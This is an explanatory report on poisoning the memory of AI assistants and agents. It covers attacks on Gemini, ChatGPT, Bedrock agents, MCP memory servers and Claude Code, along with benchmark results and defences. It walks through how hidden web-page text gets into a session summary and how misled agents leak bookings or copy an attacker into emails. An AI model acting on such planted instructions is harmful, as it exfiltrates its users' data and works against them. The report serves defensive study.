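One way to reduce the interruptions is to ask only about risky memories. The security company Forcepoint proposed this after building a demonstration in which hidden text on a web page makes a travel assistant store a fake booking provider. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* (2026), a program would score each memory for risk before the assistant stored it. It could then reject the memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) reports that the score would rise if the text was written to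 shape future behaviour or introduced a new domain, contact or vendor. Payment instructions and banking details would carry extra weight. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would hold the new one until the user confirmed it.

This should work well when a supplier's bank details suddenly change. It would probably work less well for a first recommendation in a field where the user has no stored preference, because the new memory would contradict nothing. The scoring also relies on rules of thumb, and an attacker who knows them can choose blander wording.

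Notifying users after saving a memory interrupts them less than asking first, but they have to understand the notice and act on it. In Rehberger's test, Gemini's notice linked to the page of saved information, where a user could delete the false entry within seconds. But someone who had just asked to hear more about the document might well ignore the notice or assume that Gemini had saved something useful. The false entry would be easier to spot if the notice showed the saved text instead of only a message that memory had changed.

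A list of saved memories doesn't prevent a write, so its value depends on how often people check it. Suppose a user checks every 30 days and an attacker is equally likely to plant an entry on any day. The entry will remain for 15 days on average, even if the user recognises it at the next check. With SpAIware, that would mean about two weeks of leaked conversations. An entry that biases recommendations would matter only if the user asked a relevant question in that time. Many people check far less often, and TechRadar says a sizeable share of users never look at such settings.

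Users still need a list of saved memories so they can remove entries they approved by mistake. The list may also be the only way to find an entry that an attacker planted before the other controls existed. The three measures work best together, with the assistant requesting approval for the riskiest memories, notifying users of the rest, and keeping a complete list for later checks.

### How the products handle memory today

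The vendors' documentation gives users ways to inspect and delete memories, but says much less about approving them.

| Product | What can lead to a memory | What the user can inspect | How to avoid creating one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The user's request, details that ChatGPT considers useful, and a background process that draws on past chats | A summary or, in the older version, a list of saved memories; sources below some answers | Use a temporary chat |
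| Gemini | An entry that the user types in settings or a request in a chat; Gemini can also draw on past chats | Saved information in the "Personal context" settings | Use a temporary chat |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Preferences, details of past work and explicit instructions | A list of saved memories | Turn memory off |

Microsoft says Copilot users can view saved memories, delete them individually, or turn the feature off. It also says it filters for known injection patterns and separates user instructions from outside content. Its report does not describe Copilot asking users to approve a memory.

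Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes two ways users can save information, by typing an entry in the settings or by asking Gemini to remember something during a chat. In Rehberger's attack, Gemini mistook a planted request to remember something for one from the user. Rehberger promised to amend his post if Google changed this behaviour. The post has no amendment, but that is weak evidence that Gemini still behaves this way.

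Gemini can also use earlier conversations directly. Google introduced this feature in August 2025 and turned it on by default, according to the company's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the feature would reach free and paying users. Users can prevent a suspicious document from influencing later conversations through this feature by turning it off or using a temporary chat, but they have to suspect the document first.

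ChatGPT has moved furthest from saving each memory as a separate, visible event. When its memory feature launched in 2024, it saved memories only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which builds memories from many past chats without the user asking. The company released a much more capable version in June 2026, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts would soon get dreaming for the first time.

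OpenAI's help pages differ on whether ChatGPT saves memories without being asked. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. *Memory in ChatGPT* also includes details that ChatGPT selects as useful. As of late October 2026, that page mentioned no notice or approval request when ChatGPT writes to memory.

Dreaming makes both harder to provide. It combines information from many conversations in the background, so there may be no single moment when a user would recognise what they were approving. OpenAI could collect the changes for users to review, but they would then have to read many small revisions.

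OpenAI offers a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, which users can correct. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details, so a summary that looks normal doesn't rule out a poisoned memory. In some accounts, users can switch back to the older list of individual memories, which is easier to check.

ChatGPT can also show the sources it used to personalise an answer, such as a saved memory, a past chat or an email. This provenance is particularly useful against biased recommendations because the user sees it with the advice. If ChatGPT recommends a company and the sources include a memory the user doesn't recognise, they can delete that memory. But OpenAI warns that the sources may not show everything that shaped an answer.

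Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, where anyone can send the user an email. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how the memory system separates a stranger's claims from facts about the user.

Removing a poisoned memory has also become more complicated. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and telling ChatGPT not to mention something leaves the original source in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove information fully to delete the memory, the chat where it first appeared, and any copies in files or connected apps. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Someone who finds a poisoned entry therefore also needs to find the conversation it came from.

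## A travel agent on Amazon Bedrock that summarises its own sessions

Gemini saved Rehberger's false facts when the user answered a question, but an agent on Amazon Bedrock can save false information without any answer from the user. Companies build their own agents on Bedrock, a platform from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. If a developer turns memory on, a language model summarises each session after it ends, and later sessions load the summary. In *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how a web page can plant an instruction in that summary.

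### From a park guide to a leaked booking

Unit 42 built a chatbot that could book, look up and cancel trips, and read web pages. Each user had a separate memory, so a poisoned summary could affect only the person who had shared the page with the chatbot. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user a link to a guide to American national parks, with instructions hidden in the page's code.
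2. The user asks the chatbot to read the guide. It answers normally, because the hidden text targets the summary and not the conversation.
3. The session ends and a language model summarises it. The transcript includes the text of the page, and the model copies the planted instruction into the summary under an invented heading.
4. Several days later, the user comes back to book a flight, and Bedrock loads the summary into the new session's system prompt.
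5. The agent books the flight. It also adds the booking details to the end of an address on the attacker's server and requests that address, using the tool it normally uses to read web pages.

The user sees only a confirmed booking.

In step 3, Bedrock's summary template puts the transcript between two markers and the summarising guidelines outside them. The hidden text included copies of the markers, so part of it appeared to be outside the transcript, where the guidelines go. The default template's wording also helped the attacker, because it requires "at least" the user's goals and the assistant's actions, which leaves room for other topics, and includes an instruction never to forget any detail.

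Bedrock loads the summary automatically, so P(retrieval | write) is 1 until the summary expires. Unit 42 showed that the attack can work but didn't measure how often it does, so the other two factors are unknown.

### Changing one setting at a time

The attack relied on five conditions. Memory was on, the agent used the default summary template, the summary had not expired when the user returned, the web tool could request any address, and Bedrock's filtering service, Guardrails, was off.

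Bedrock agents keep context only within a session by default, according to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*. With memory off, the write in step 3 cannot happen, but an attacker could still use a different hidden instruction to attack the session in which the agent reads the page.

Developers can rewrite the summary template or add a program that processes the finished summary. A program that kept only the two expected topics would have deleted the invented heading, but an attacker could then try to get the instruction listed among the user's goals. Leaving tool results out of the transcript would be a stronger defence, because Unit 42 identifies them as the only part the attacker controlled. The agent would then remember a page's contents only if it had repeated them in its answer. Unit 42 did not test either change.

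**Retention.** Summaries last 30 days by default, and AWS lets developers choose any period from 1 to 365 days. One day would have stopped this demonstration at step 4. More generally, if a user returns at random times, once every *g* days on average, the chance that they return before a summary expires after *d* days is

1 − e^(−*d*/*g*)

For someone who returns once a month on average, this gives 21% with a retention period of 7 days, 63% with 30 days and over 99.9% with 365 days.

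However, a poisoned instruction might persist after the summary that first contained it expires. The default template also includes earlier summaries in the model's prompt, along with an instruction to record the details of every action the agent took. Once the agent has contacted the attacker's server, the next summary may include the server's address, and that summary has a new expiry date. Unit 42 didn't test this either.

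### How an allowlist works, and how data still gets out

The attack used the web tool both to fetch the page and to send out the booking details. Unit 42 recommends limiting the sites the tool can reach.

An allowlist limits which sites the tool can contact, and it works outside the language model. Before the tool sends a request, an ordinary program checks the site's name in the address against the developer's list and refuses the request if the name isn't there. An agent with a poisoned memory can still try to contact the attacker's server, but the request never leaves. The program also has to check any address to which a site redirects the tool.

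If the travel agent had been limited to a list of airlines, hotels and official park websites, it could not have read the attacker's guide or sent the booking to the attacker. Unit 42 also suggests blocking known malicious sites, but this is weaker protection because an attacker can register a new one.

The drawback is that people want a travel assistant to read pages they find themselves. The agent can send data to any site it may read, because the address its web tool requests can carry data, as in SpAIware. A developer therefore can't allow many sites for reading and only a few for sending.

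Data can leave through a permitted site because the list of permitted sites controls where a request goes, but not what it contains or who can see it on arrival. For example, if the list includes a blogging platform that shows authors the full addresses their visitors requested, an attacker could open an account there and read a user's booking from an address the agent requested. Cloud storage services that host many customers under one site name pose a similar problem. Hostile text can also reach the agent through reviews and comments that strangers post on permitted sites.

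Developers can tighten the list by naming exact pages instead of whole sites. They can also replace the general web tool with narrower ones. A tool for checking flights could accept only a flight number and build the address itself, leaving almost no room in it for other data. Neither change would remove the planted instruction from memory, just as OpenAI's fix for ChatGPT's image leak left false memories in place.

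### Asking the user, or sticking to a plan

Bedrock can also prompt the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents* recommends this especially for actions that change data. A developer who followed that advice might require confirmation for bookings but not for reading web pages, which seems harmless. Even if reading a page also required confirmation, the user would need to see the full address to notice their booking details at the end of it.

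AWS describes another defence, in which the agent plans all its actions at the start and a program blocks any that aren't in the plan. This should work well against an ordinary injection, because a web page that the agent reads halfway through a task can't add a new action. It works poorly against a poisoned memory, because Bedrock loads memory before the agent starts planning. In Unit 42's demonstration, the agent's plan included the attacker's steps. AWS acknowledges a similar limit when the user's prompt is malicious.

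### Would Guardrails have stopped it?

Unit 42 discussed the research with Amazon before publishing it. Amazon's representatives considered the risk easy to mitigate and said that Guardrails provides effective protection when its prompt-attack policy is on. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and an optional pre-processing prompt can mitigate this attack, but doesn't report testing it with either one on.

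*Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, AWS's own guidance, casts doubt on this. It says a guardrail attached to an agent checks the user's input and the agent's final answer, but not its tools' inputs or outputs. In the demonstration, the hidden text came out of a tool and the booking details went into one. The post doesn't say whether a guardrail also checks the prompt for the summary, where it might also have caught the attack.

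The pre-processing prompt has a similar gap. AWS's *Prompt injection security* describes it as a check on whether the user's input is safe, but the user had only made an ordinary request containing a link.

Developers can close these gaps by calling Guardrails from the code of each tool. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* provides code for Strands, AWS's toolkit for building agents. The code checks content before it reaches the model, before a tool runs and after the tool returns a result. With these checks, the travel agent's filter would scan both the park guide and the outgoing address, though it could still fail to flag them.

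In a separate test of Bedrock applications with several agents, Unit 42 found that the prompt-attack guardrail stopped its attacks. But Unit 42 describes the risk there as adversarial user input, which an attached guardrail checks, so the result is weaker evidence that the guardrail would stop attacks in text from a web page.

Amazon's reply is therefore reasonable if enabling Guardrails includes adding these calls to the tools, but a developer could easily take the reply to mean that attaching a guardrail is enough. AWS itself calls the retrieval of outside content "the most commonly missed surface".

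### Was it a flaw in the platform?

Unit 42 says the attack reveals a wider, unsolved problem with language models, not a vulnerability in Bedrock. It is correct that this is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, because nobody bypassed an access control and each user's memory stayed separate.

AWS also makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection in their applications. It compares this to SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, which customers also have to prevent in their own code. But customers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing data to the database separately from commands. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents* acknowledges that indirect prompt injection has no single fix like this.

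Some of the conditions for the attack were also AWS's choices. When a developer turned memory on, the default template mixed the page's text with the user's words and asked for every detail. Bedrock then put the resulting summary in the system prompt, where models tend to give text more weight. It seems fairer to call this setup an insecure default than a platform vulnerability or a customer's mistake.

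AWS has since closed this version of Bedrock Agents to new customers and directs them to a newer platform, AgentCore. Unit 42 found a different problem in AgentCore in April 2026. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, AgentCore's starter toolkit created permissions that let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the account. An attacker who took over one agent could write to the others' memories directly, without going through a web page or a session summary. AWS responded that nobody should use those permissions in production.

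### Nine weaknesses behind automatic writing

Bedrock's session summary is one of four events that can trigger a memory write, along with explicit instructions, standing policies and new procedures. Dash and colleagues call these events "write channels" and identify nine weaknesses that make them exploitable, five of which clearly apply to the travel agent.

| Weakness | Channels affected | In the travel agent? |
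|---|---|---|
| The model can't reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction | Yes, the copied markers exploited this |
| The model loses track of which source a text came from | Policy, summary | Yes |
| The policy on what to save is vague | Policy | No, the template asks for every detail |
| The summary prompt doesn't separate trusted from untrusted sources | Summary | Yes |
| Nothing checks a memory before the system stores it | Instruction, policy, summary | Yes, unless the developer adds a check |
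| All sources share one context | Instruction, policy, summary | Yes |
| An attacker can trigger a summary by supplying a long text | Summary | Not needed, since every session ends in a summary |
| Nothing checks new procedures | Procedure | No, it doesn't write procedures |
| The agent reinforces a bad procedure each time it runs without an error | Procedure | No |

Dash and colleagues link the first weakness only to explicit instructions, but Unit 42 used a page to exploit it through a summary. A defence that looks only for commands to save something would therefore miss some of these attacks.

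Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks of six kinds, to measure the risk. The hostile text appears in material such as emails, files, Slack messages and web pages. After the agent finishes its task, a language model judges whether the attacker's instruction is in memory. If it is, the agent receives a related request in a new session, and the judge decides whether the response reflects the instruction.

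Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success of each kind of attack:

| Attack | Stored: OpenClaw | Stored: Hermes | Overall: OpenClaw | Overall: Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 43% | 8% | 37% |
| Command that waits for a routine "yes" | 68% | 76% | 9% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 85% | 5% | 59% |
| Plainly stated false fact | 8% | 65% | 0.5% | 27% |
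| False record of a past task | 32% | 73% | 4% | 26% |
| Hostile step in a new procedure | n/a | 58% | n/a | 36% |

Hermes stored the attack on summaries more often than any other. This attack repeats a claim in different words so that the model treats the claim as important. Hermes condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit an attacker can easily reach with a long document.

### Does a more useful memory have to be less safe?

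Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. An agent that saves freely has more to draw on later, and one that loads its memories automatically doesn't depend on searching at the right time. Bedrock, like Hermes, loads its memories automatically.

The evidence for greater exposure is fairly strong, but MPBench didn't measure whether Hermes performs better than OpenClaw on legitimate tasks. The comparison also covers only two agents, which differ in many ways, and one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Rates in real use could be lower, because the follow-up requests in the tests always concerned the subject of the poisoned memory, which makes retrieval more likely. They could also be higher, because the hostile text in the email, Slack and web tests was labelled as untrusted, and a real agent might not get that label.

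A study that measured both security and usefulness found a less severe trade-off.

### An email from a new colleague

The attack on the travel agent required its user to share a link with it, but an assistant that monitors an inbox processes messages without being asked. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a July 2026 study from New Mexico State University, tested attacks sent through emails and calendar invitations. The researchers adapted five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) into office assistants and ran each on four language models. They gave the assistants memories of a simulated working week, then tried each of 16 attacks five times.

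In one attack, an outside company emails to introduce a new colleague who handles records, and politely asks the recipient to include her on proposals and contracts. If the assistant remembers the request, it may copy her in when the user later asks it to send a proposal. The data leaves through the assistant's own email tool, so an allowlist of web addresses wouldn't stop it.

The assistants stored the hostile content about 98% of the time and followed it about 60% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL sometimes failed to store it, because they rewrite content before saving it and can lose the attacker's meaning. ExpeL was the least likely to follow the planted content, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. It treats memories as examples of past tasks rather than as facts.

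These rates are much higher than those in *MemoryDojo*, where attacks on Letta never succeeded. This is probably partly because the New Mexico researchers reworded their emails to resemble the requests users would later make, then tested the assistants with exactly those requests. Their assistants also had only 32 earlier events in memory. The results show how well an attack can work when the user makes a request that the email was written to resemble, which is less common in daily use.

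Filters also missed most of the politely worded emails. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injections, it caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that described false facts or made requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of either kind. Unit 42's page would probably be easier for a filter to spot than the email about the new colleague, because the page contains copied markers and explicit instructions.

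The researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, checks a memory's possible effect and its source. In its strictest version, a language model scores each new memory on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, how trustworthy its source is and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the memory has manipulated the first model. Another check screens memories when the agent retrieves them.

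With the strictest policy alone, the assistants on the three stronger models stored 15% of the attacks on average. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, applied the checklist badly and stored 77%. With the retrieval check added, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the stronger models and 20% on Llama.

Usefulness fell only slightly in most cases. A-Mem's score for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the stricter settings. ExpeL's score fell further as the policy became stricter, and results with Llama varied widely. The researchers measured this on their simulated week, so an assistant with years of real correspondence might lose more. AM-Sentry also calls a language model whenever the agent saves or retrieves a memory, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run.

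The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could try to make a message look as if it came from a more trusted source. The checklist gives an unknown outsider a trust score of 0 and a colleague 0.8, so the same false contact would have a better chance of getting into memory if the attacker sent it from a colleague's account.

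## Memory servers connected through the Model Context Protocol

AM-Sentry can only score a memory's source if it has a record of that source. Many agents keep their memories in a separate program, called a memory server, which may receive the text of a memory without any record of where the agent found it. Some of the server's own settings also determine whether a stranger can write to the memory without going through the agent.

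Agents usually connect to memory servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold increase this year.

### How an agent saves a memory on a server

The user works in a client, such as a chat app or a code editor, and the client connects to the server. Saving a memory then takes four steps:

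1. The client requests a list of the server's tools and passes it to the language model.
2. The model chooses a tool, such as one for adding a memory, and writes the text.
3. The client sends the call to the server, sometimes after asking the user.
4. The server saves the text and returns a result, which the client adds to the model's context.

*Tools* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol specification, describes tools as "model-controlled". The model can find and call them without the user mentioning memory.

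The simplest example is the knowledge-graph memory server, which the protocol's maintainers publish as a reference. It stores entities (such as a person or a company), relations between them, and observations, which are short statements about an entity. Glama's *Knowledge Graph Memory Server* lists only one setting, the location of the file that holds the memories. Mem0's OpenMemory also keeps its data on the user's machine, but it is designed to let several clients share one memory.

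| | Knowledge-graph server | OpenMemory |
|---|---|---|
| Write | `create_entities`, `create_relations`, `add_observations` | `add_memories` |
| Read | `read_graph`, `search_nodes`, `open_nodes` | `search_memory`, `list_memories` |
| Delete | `delete_entities`, `delete_relations`, `delete_observations` | `delete_all_memories` |
| Location of the data | One file, `memory.json` by default | A store on the user's machine |

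The model can call all of these tools, including the ones that delete. An observation in the knowledge-graph server has no separate field for its source, so the server can't distinguish something the user said from something the agent read on a web page. The server's documentation, as copied in Archestra's *Model Context Protocol Servers*, also suggests instructing the model to update its memory with any new information from the interaction. Dash and colleagues identified this kind of standing policy as a write channel, and the new information could come from a hostile page.

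Sharing memory between clients adds another risk. Mem0 gives the example of storing something in the code editor Cursor and retrieving it later in Claude. An attacker therefore only needs to plant a false entry through the client that saves memories most freely, and the client with the most powerful tools can later retrieve it. Mem0 also stresses that nothing goes to the cloud, which is good for privacy, but an agent can poison a local store just as easily.

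### Local programs, network services and websites

mcp.directory's *Knowledge Graph Memory* labels the reference server "Local (stdio)". This means that the client starts the server on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly, so other computers and websites can't connect to it. However, any program that can edit the user's files can change the memory file. That may include the agent itself, if it has a general tool for editing files.

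mcp-memory-service, another popular memory server, also runs this way by default. But users can turn on an HTTP mode, which adds a web dashboard and lets other programs connect over a network. In Pluto Security's *Total Recall*, researchers at a company that sells security for AI tools describe how this mode could open the memory to any website the user visited.

Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading data at another address. A server can list the sites, or origins, that are exempt from this rule, and mcp-memory-service exempted all of them by default. If the user had also enabled anonymous access, which removed the need for a password or key, any malicious page they visited could use their browser to request their memories and send them to the attacker.

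Three settings limit this kind of attack, but each stops different attackers:

- The server can listen only on the user's own machine. This keeps out other computers on the network, but not a malicious website, whose requests come from a browser on that machine.
- The server can permit only the dashboard's own origin. This stops an ordinary malicious page from reading memories, but not a program that connects directly without a browser. Browsers also send some simple requests and only withhold the reply, so this setting alone is weak protection against writes.
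- The server can require an API key, a secret that a program sends with each request. This stops both the website and the stranger on the network, provided that the server checks the key everywhere.

The server permitted every origin and listened on every network interface by default, but users had to turn on HTTP mode and anonymous access themselves. Pluto Security is therefore only partly right to argue that the unsafe settings were defaults and so nobody had misconfigured anything. Still, OSV's *CVE-2026-33010* (2026) calls anonymous access the simplest way to get the dashboard working without OAuth, a standard system for granting programs limited access. Many users would understandably choose anonymous access for that reason.

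The evidence that a website could also poison the memory is weaker than the evidence that it could steal from it. Pluto Security and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2625* both state that a website could write to the memory, but the code that Pluto Security prints gives anonymous callers only read access, and its demonstration only reads memories. Pluto Security doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Even read access would help an attacker who planned to poison the memory by another route, because they would no longer have to guess which suppliers and projects to mention. An attacker who could also delete entries could remove the true ones that compete with the false one, and *L* in the condition from the MINJA retest would fall to zero.

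### Four advisories on one memory server

mcp-memory-service had four published security advisories in 2026. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

| Advisory | Severity | Affected versions | Settings required | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-29787 | 5.3 | Before 10.21.0 | HTTP mode and anonymous access | Read system details and the location of the memory database |
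| CVE-2026-33010 | 8.1 | Before 10.25.1 | HTTP mode, anonymous access and the default origins | Read memories through a website, and reportedly change or delete them |
| CVE-2026-49291 | 8.1 | Before 10.65.3 | OAuth, and a client with read-only access | Write and delete memories through that client |
| CVE-2026-50027 | 9.8 | Before 10.67.1 | HTTP mode, even with an API key or OAuth | Upload, read and delete memories without credentials |

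CVE-2026-50027 is the clearest example of a flaw that allows memory poisoning. According to the GitLab Advisory Database (2026), the server checked credentials on its main memory routes but not on any of its document routes. An owner who had set an API key in response to the earlier problems was therefore still exposed to anyone who could reach the server. Owners needed to install the fixed version and keep the server off the network until they had done so.

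Pluto Security built a working demonstration of the website attack but reports no real victims. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-29787* gives the leak of system details an exploit prediction score of 0.0, which means the estimated chance of attacks in the near future is very low. That score doesn't cover the more serious vulnerabilities.

A related weakness, DNS rebinding, affects many kinds of MCP server. The user's browser loads a malicious page from the attacker's machine, and the attacker then points the page's domain name at the user's machine. The browser still treats both machines as the same site, so it lets the page read replies from the MCP server.

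Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to prevent this by checking the origin of incoming requests, but several of the protocol's official development kits did not check it by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) describes the problem in the Python kit, for servers that run on the user's machine over HTTP without authentication. OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42559* describe it in the Go and Rust kits, both fixed in version 1.4.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-63118* describes it in the Ruby kit, fixed in version 0.23.0. None of these advisories is specifically about memory, but a memory server built with an affected kit could have the same weakness unless its developer added the check.

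### Whose memory, and which rights?

A server with several users has to determine whose memory to open. One independently developed server for Mem0, described in Glama's *mcp openmemory*, keeps a separate memory for each user identifier. If a request has no identifier, the server uses a default one, so all callers who omit an identifier share a memory. This sharing, which may be unintended, recreates the condition that MINJA depends on.

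Another server, described in PyPI's *Open-source MCP server for mem0*, takes the user's identifier from the web address the client connects to, which is "default" in the sample address. Identifiers like these prevent accidental mixing of memories, but they don't prove who is calling. Someone who can reach the server could enter a colleague's identifier and write to that person's memory, unless another program checks the caller's identity first.

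Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends taking the user's identity from a verified access token, not from whatever the client supplies. That advice also applies to handles, identifiers for data that a server keeps between calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so servers now pass handles to the model, which sends them back as ordinary text. An attacker could supply another user's handle and mislead the model into sending it. The server can prevent this by checking that the handle belongs to the verified user, but the agent can still poison its own user's memory.

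Agent identifiers can limit the damage within one user's account. The sample configuration in *mem0 mcp* includes identifiers for the user, the agent and the app. If a server keeps the memories of a browsing agent and a payment agent separate, a false note that the browsing agent saves from a web page won't reach the payment agent. This separation also keeps the payment agent from using legitimate information that the browsing agent learned.

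A server can also let some clients read memories but not write them. This suits an agent that browses the web, because a hostile page can't make the agent call a write tool it isn't allowed to use. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server list only the tools a caller is allowed to use, but the server also has to check the caller's rights when a call arrives.

CVE-2026-49291 is a flaw in mcp-memory-service, which enforced read-only rights in its web interface but not when the same client made a call through MCP. Even with proper checks, a read-only agent can load a false memory that another client saved.

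### When the caller is genuine

Authentication does not stop an authorised agent from saving content it read on a hostile page. The client attaches the user's genuine credentials to the call, and the server correctly accepts them. This is the confused deputy problem again, and stronger passwords or stricter origin checks would not prevent it.

A history of changes can help with recovery, especially if it records the client, the user and any outside content the agent read before the write. The knowledge-graph server offers limited help by notifying subscribed clients whenever one of its tools changes the memory. A client could then tell the user, but only after the write.

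Deletion tools can remove false entries, but an attacker can also exploit them. A misled agent could delete the true entry that contradicts a false one, and OpenMemory offers a tool that clears everything. A backup that the agent can't edit would let the user restore what was lost, but only if the user noticed that something was missing.

A retention limit, like the one on Bedrock, only shortens the time in which a false entry can do damage. Mem0's *Introducing OpenMemory MCP* advertises permission-based access, but lists as an "upcoming feature" control over what the server saves, when memories expire and which clients can reach them. Without an expiry setting, someone has to find and delete old entries.

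### What the specification requires

Most of the MCP rules on user approval use "should" rather than "must". In a technical specification, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so developers can depart from it if they have a good reason.

| Subject | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Servers must validate inputs and implement proper access controls | A person should be able to refuse calls, and clients should show a tool's inputs and ask before sensitive operations |
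| Authorisation | Servers that support it must accept only tokens issued for them | Supporting it is optional |
| Servers over HTTP | Servers must check the origin of requests | They should authenticate all connections, and listen only locally when they run on the user's machine |

The recommendation to show a tool's inputs especially matters for memory, because the input to a write tool is the text the agent is about to save. But the rules on tools don't define a "sensitive operation". A client developer may well apply the term to payments and file deletion but let the agent save memories without asking the user.

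The authorisation rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) apply to servers that run over HTTP, while local servers that use stdio should take their credentials from the machine's environment. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP connections can span several systems and organisations. This makes it important to check which server a token is for, as the rules require, so that a token for a calendar server does not also give access to the user's memory.

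The July 2026 revision tightened how clients verify the service that issues their tokens, but its list of changes includes nothing about users approving tool calls. The revision therefore does more to prevent memory poisoning by impostors than by an authorised agent that a web page has misled.

### Approving a memory tool once or always

Clients commonly let a user approve a tool for one call or for all future calls. A user who approves a single call can judge that specific memory, as long as the client shows the text. Choosing "always allow" approves every later call, whatever text the agent passes to the tool. A user who chooses it when the agent saves a preference for short emails would also be approving a later call that saves false bank account details.

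Some users may never make that choice deliberately. The sample configuration in *mem0 mcp* lists the tools for adding, searching and deleting memories under "alwaysAllow". Someone who copies it into a client that supports this setting gives the agent standing permission to use all three tools before it has saved anything. In coding agents, approvals have even stayed in effect after changes to the configuration file that the user originally approved.

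A more careful configuration would always allow searches but ask the user before the agent adds or deletes a memory. This protects the store only from new attacks, because a search can still bring a false entry already in the store into the context. A write call may not include the source of the text, but the client could show the proposed memory alongside a list of the pages and emails the agent has read in the session.

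### Which servers to allow

An organisation can also keep an allowlist of the MCP servers its employees may connect to. This stops an employee from installing a malicious memory server, which could supply false memories without first tricking an agent into saving them. It does not stop a false note from entering memory through an approved server.

The Model Context Protocol specification warns that server names aren't guaranteed to be unique, so a list of approved servers that checks only names could admit an impostor. The list should identify a network server by its exact address and a local one by the program that the client starts. Specifying a minimum version would also keep out copies of mcp-memory-service with known vulnerabilities. Because a server can change its tools, an organisation may need to review it again after an update.

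Approved servers can also be dangerous when used together. A post on the protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. According to the post, the risk depends on all the tools in a session. The post also relays a commenter's proposal to block actions that could leak data, or require approval for them, once a session contains untrusted content. To work across sessions, this form of taint tracking would need the memory server to store a mark with each untrusted memory and return the mark whenever the memory is retrieved.

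### One planted note, four configurations

In an invented example, ten employees use agents that can back up company files. An attacker wants the agents to store a false address for the backup server in memory. The attacker can reach the company's network and has also put the false address on a web page that one employee's agent reads. Suppose an agent that reads the page saves the address 40% of the time, and an agent with the address in its memory retrieves it in half of its backups.

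With an open shared store, the server requires no credentials, so the attacker writes the note directly. The note is certain to be stored, and on average five of the ten agents load it.

If the shared store requires authentication, the attacker can't connect to it and has to rely on the web page. The note gets in 40% of the time, and when it does, every agent loads it, so on average two agents load it.

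**Each user has a separate store.** The server identifies each user from a verified token. Only the agent that read the page can save the note, and only for its own user, so the average falls to 0.2 agents.

When stores are separate and writes need approval, the client shows the employee the false address and the page it came from. If employees accept one in four such notes, the average falls to 0.05 agents.

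| Configuration | Average number of agents that load the note if one agent reads the page | If all ten agents read it |
|---|---|---|
| Open shared store | 5 | 5 |
| Shared store with authentication | 2 | 5 |
| Separate store for each user | 0.2 | 2 |
| Separate stores with write approval | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that each agent decides independently whether to save the note. With a shared store, at least one of the ten agents will then almost certainly save it for everyone (1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%), so authentication barely helps. Separate stores still help, but less than before, because the attacker now has a chance with every employee.

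If the employees have all chosen "always allow" for the write tool, the fourth configuration gives the same results as the third.

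## Coding agents and approvals that are given once: Claude Code and Codex

Choosing "always allow" explicitly gives an agent lasting permission, but approving a single action can also have lasting effects. Cisco researchers demonstrated this with an attack they call MemoryTrap on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's machine. After a developer approved one software installation, the installer rewrote the agent's memory for every project on that machine.

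### What the developer approved

The attack starts with a repository, the folder in which a software project keeps its code and settings:

1. The developer copies an unfamiliar repository and asks Claude Code to set it up.
2. Claude Code sees that the project depends on packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and offers to install them.
3. The developer accepts a dialog about trusting the folder and approves the installation.
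4. During the installation, npm automatically runs a malicious script. The script overwrites Claude Code's memory files for every project and changes its global settings.
5. Claude Code loads the planted text in later sessions, whichever project is open and even after a restart.

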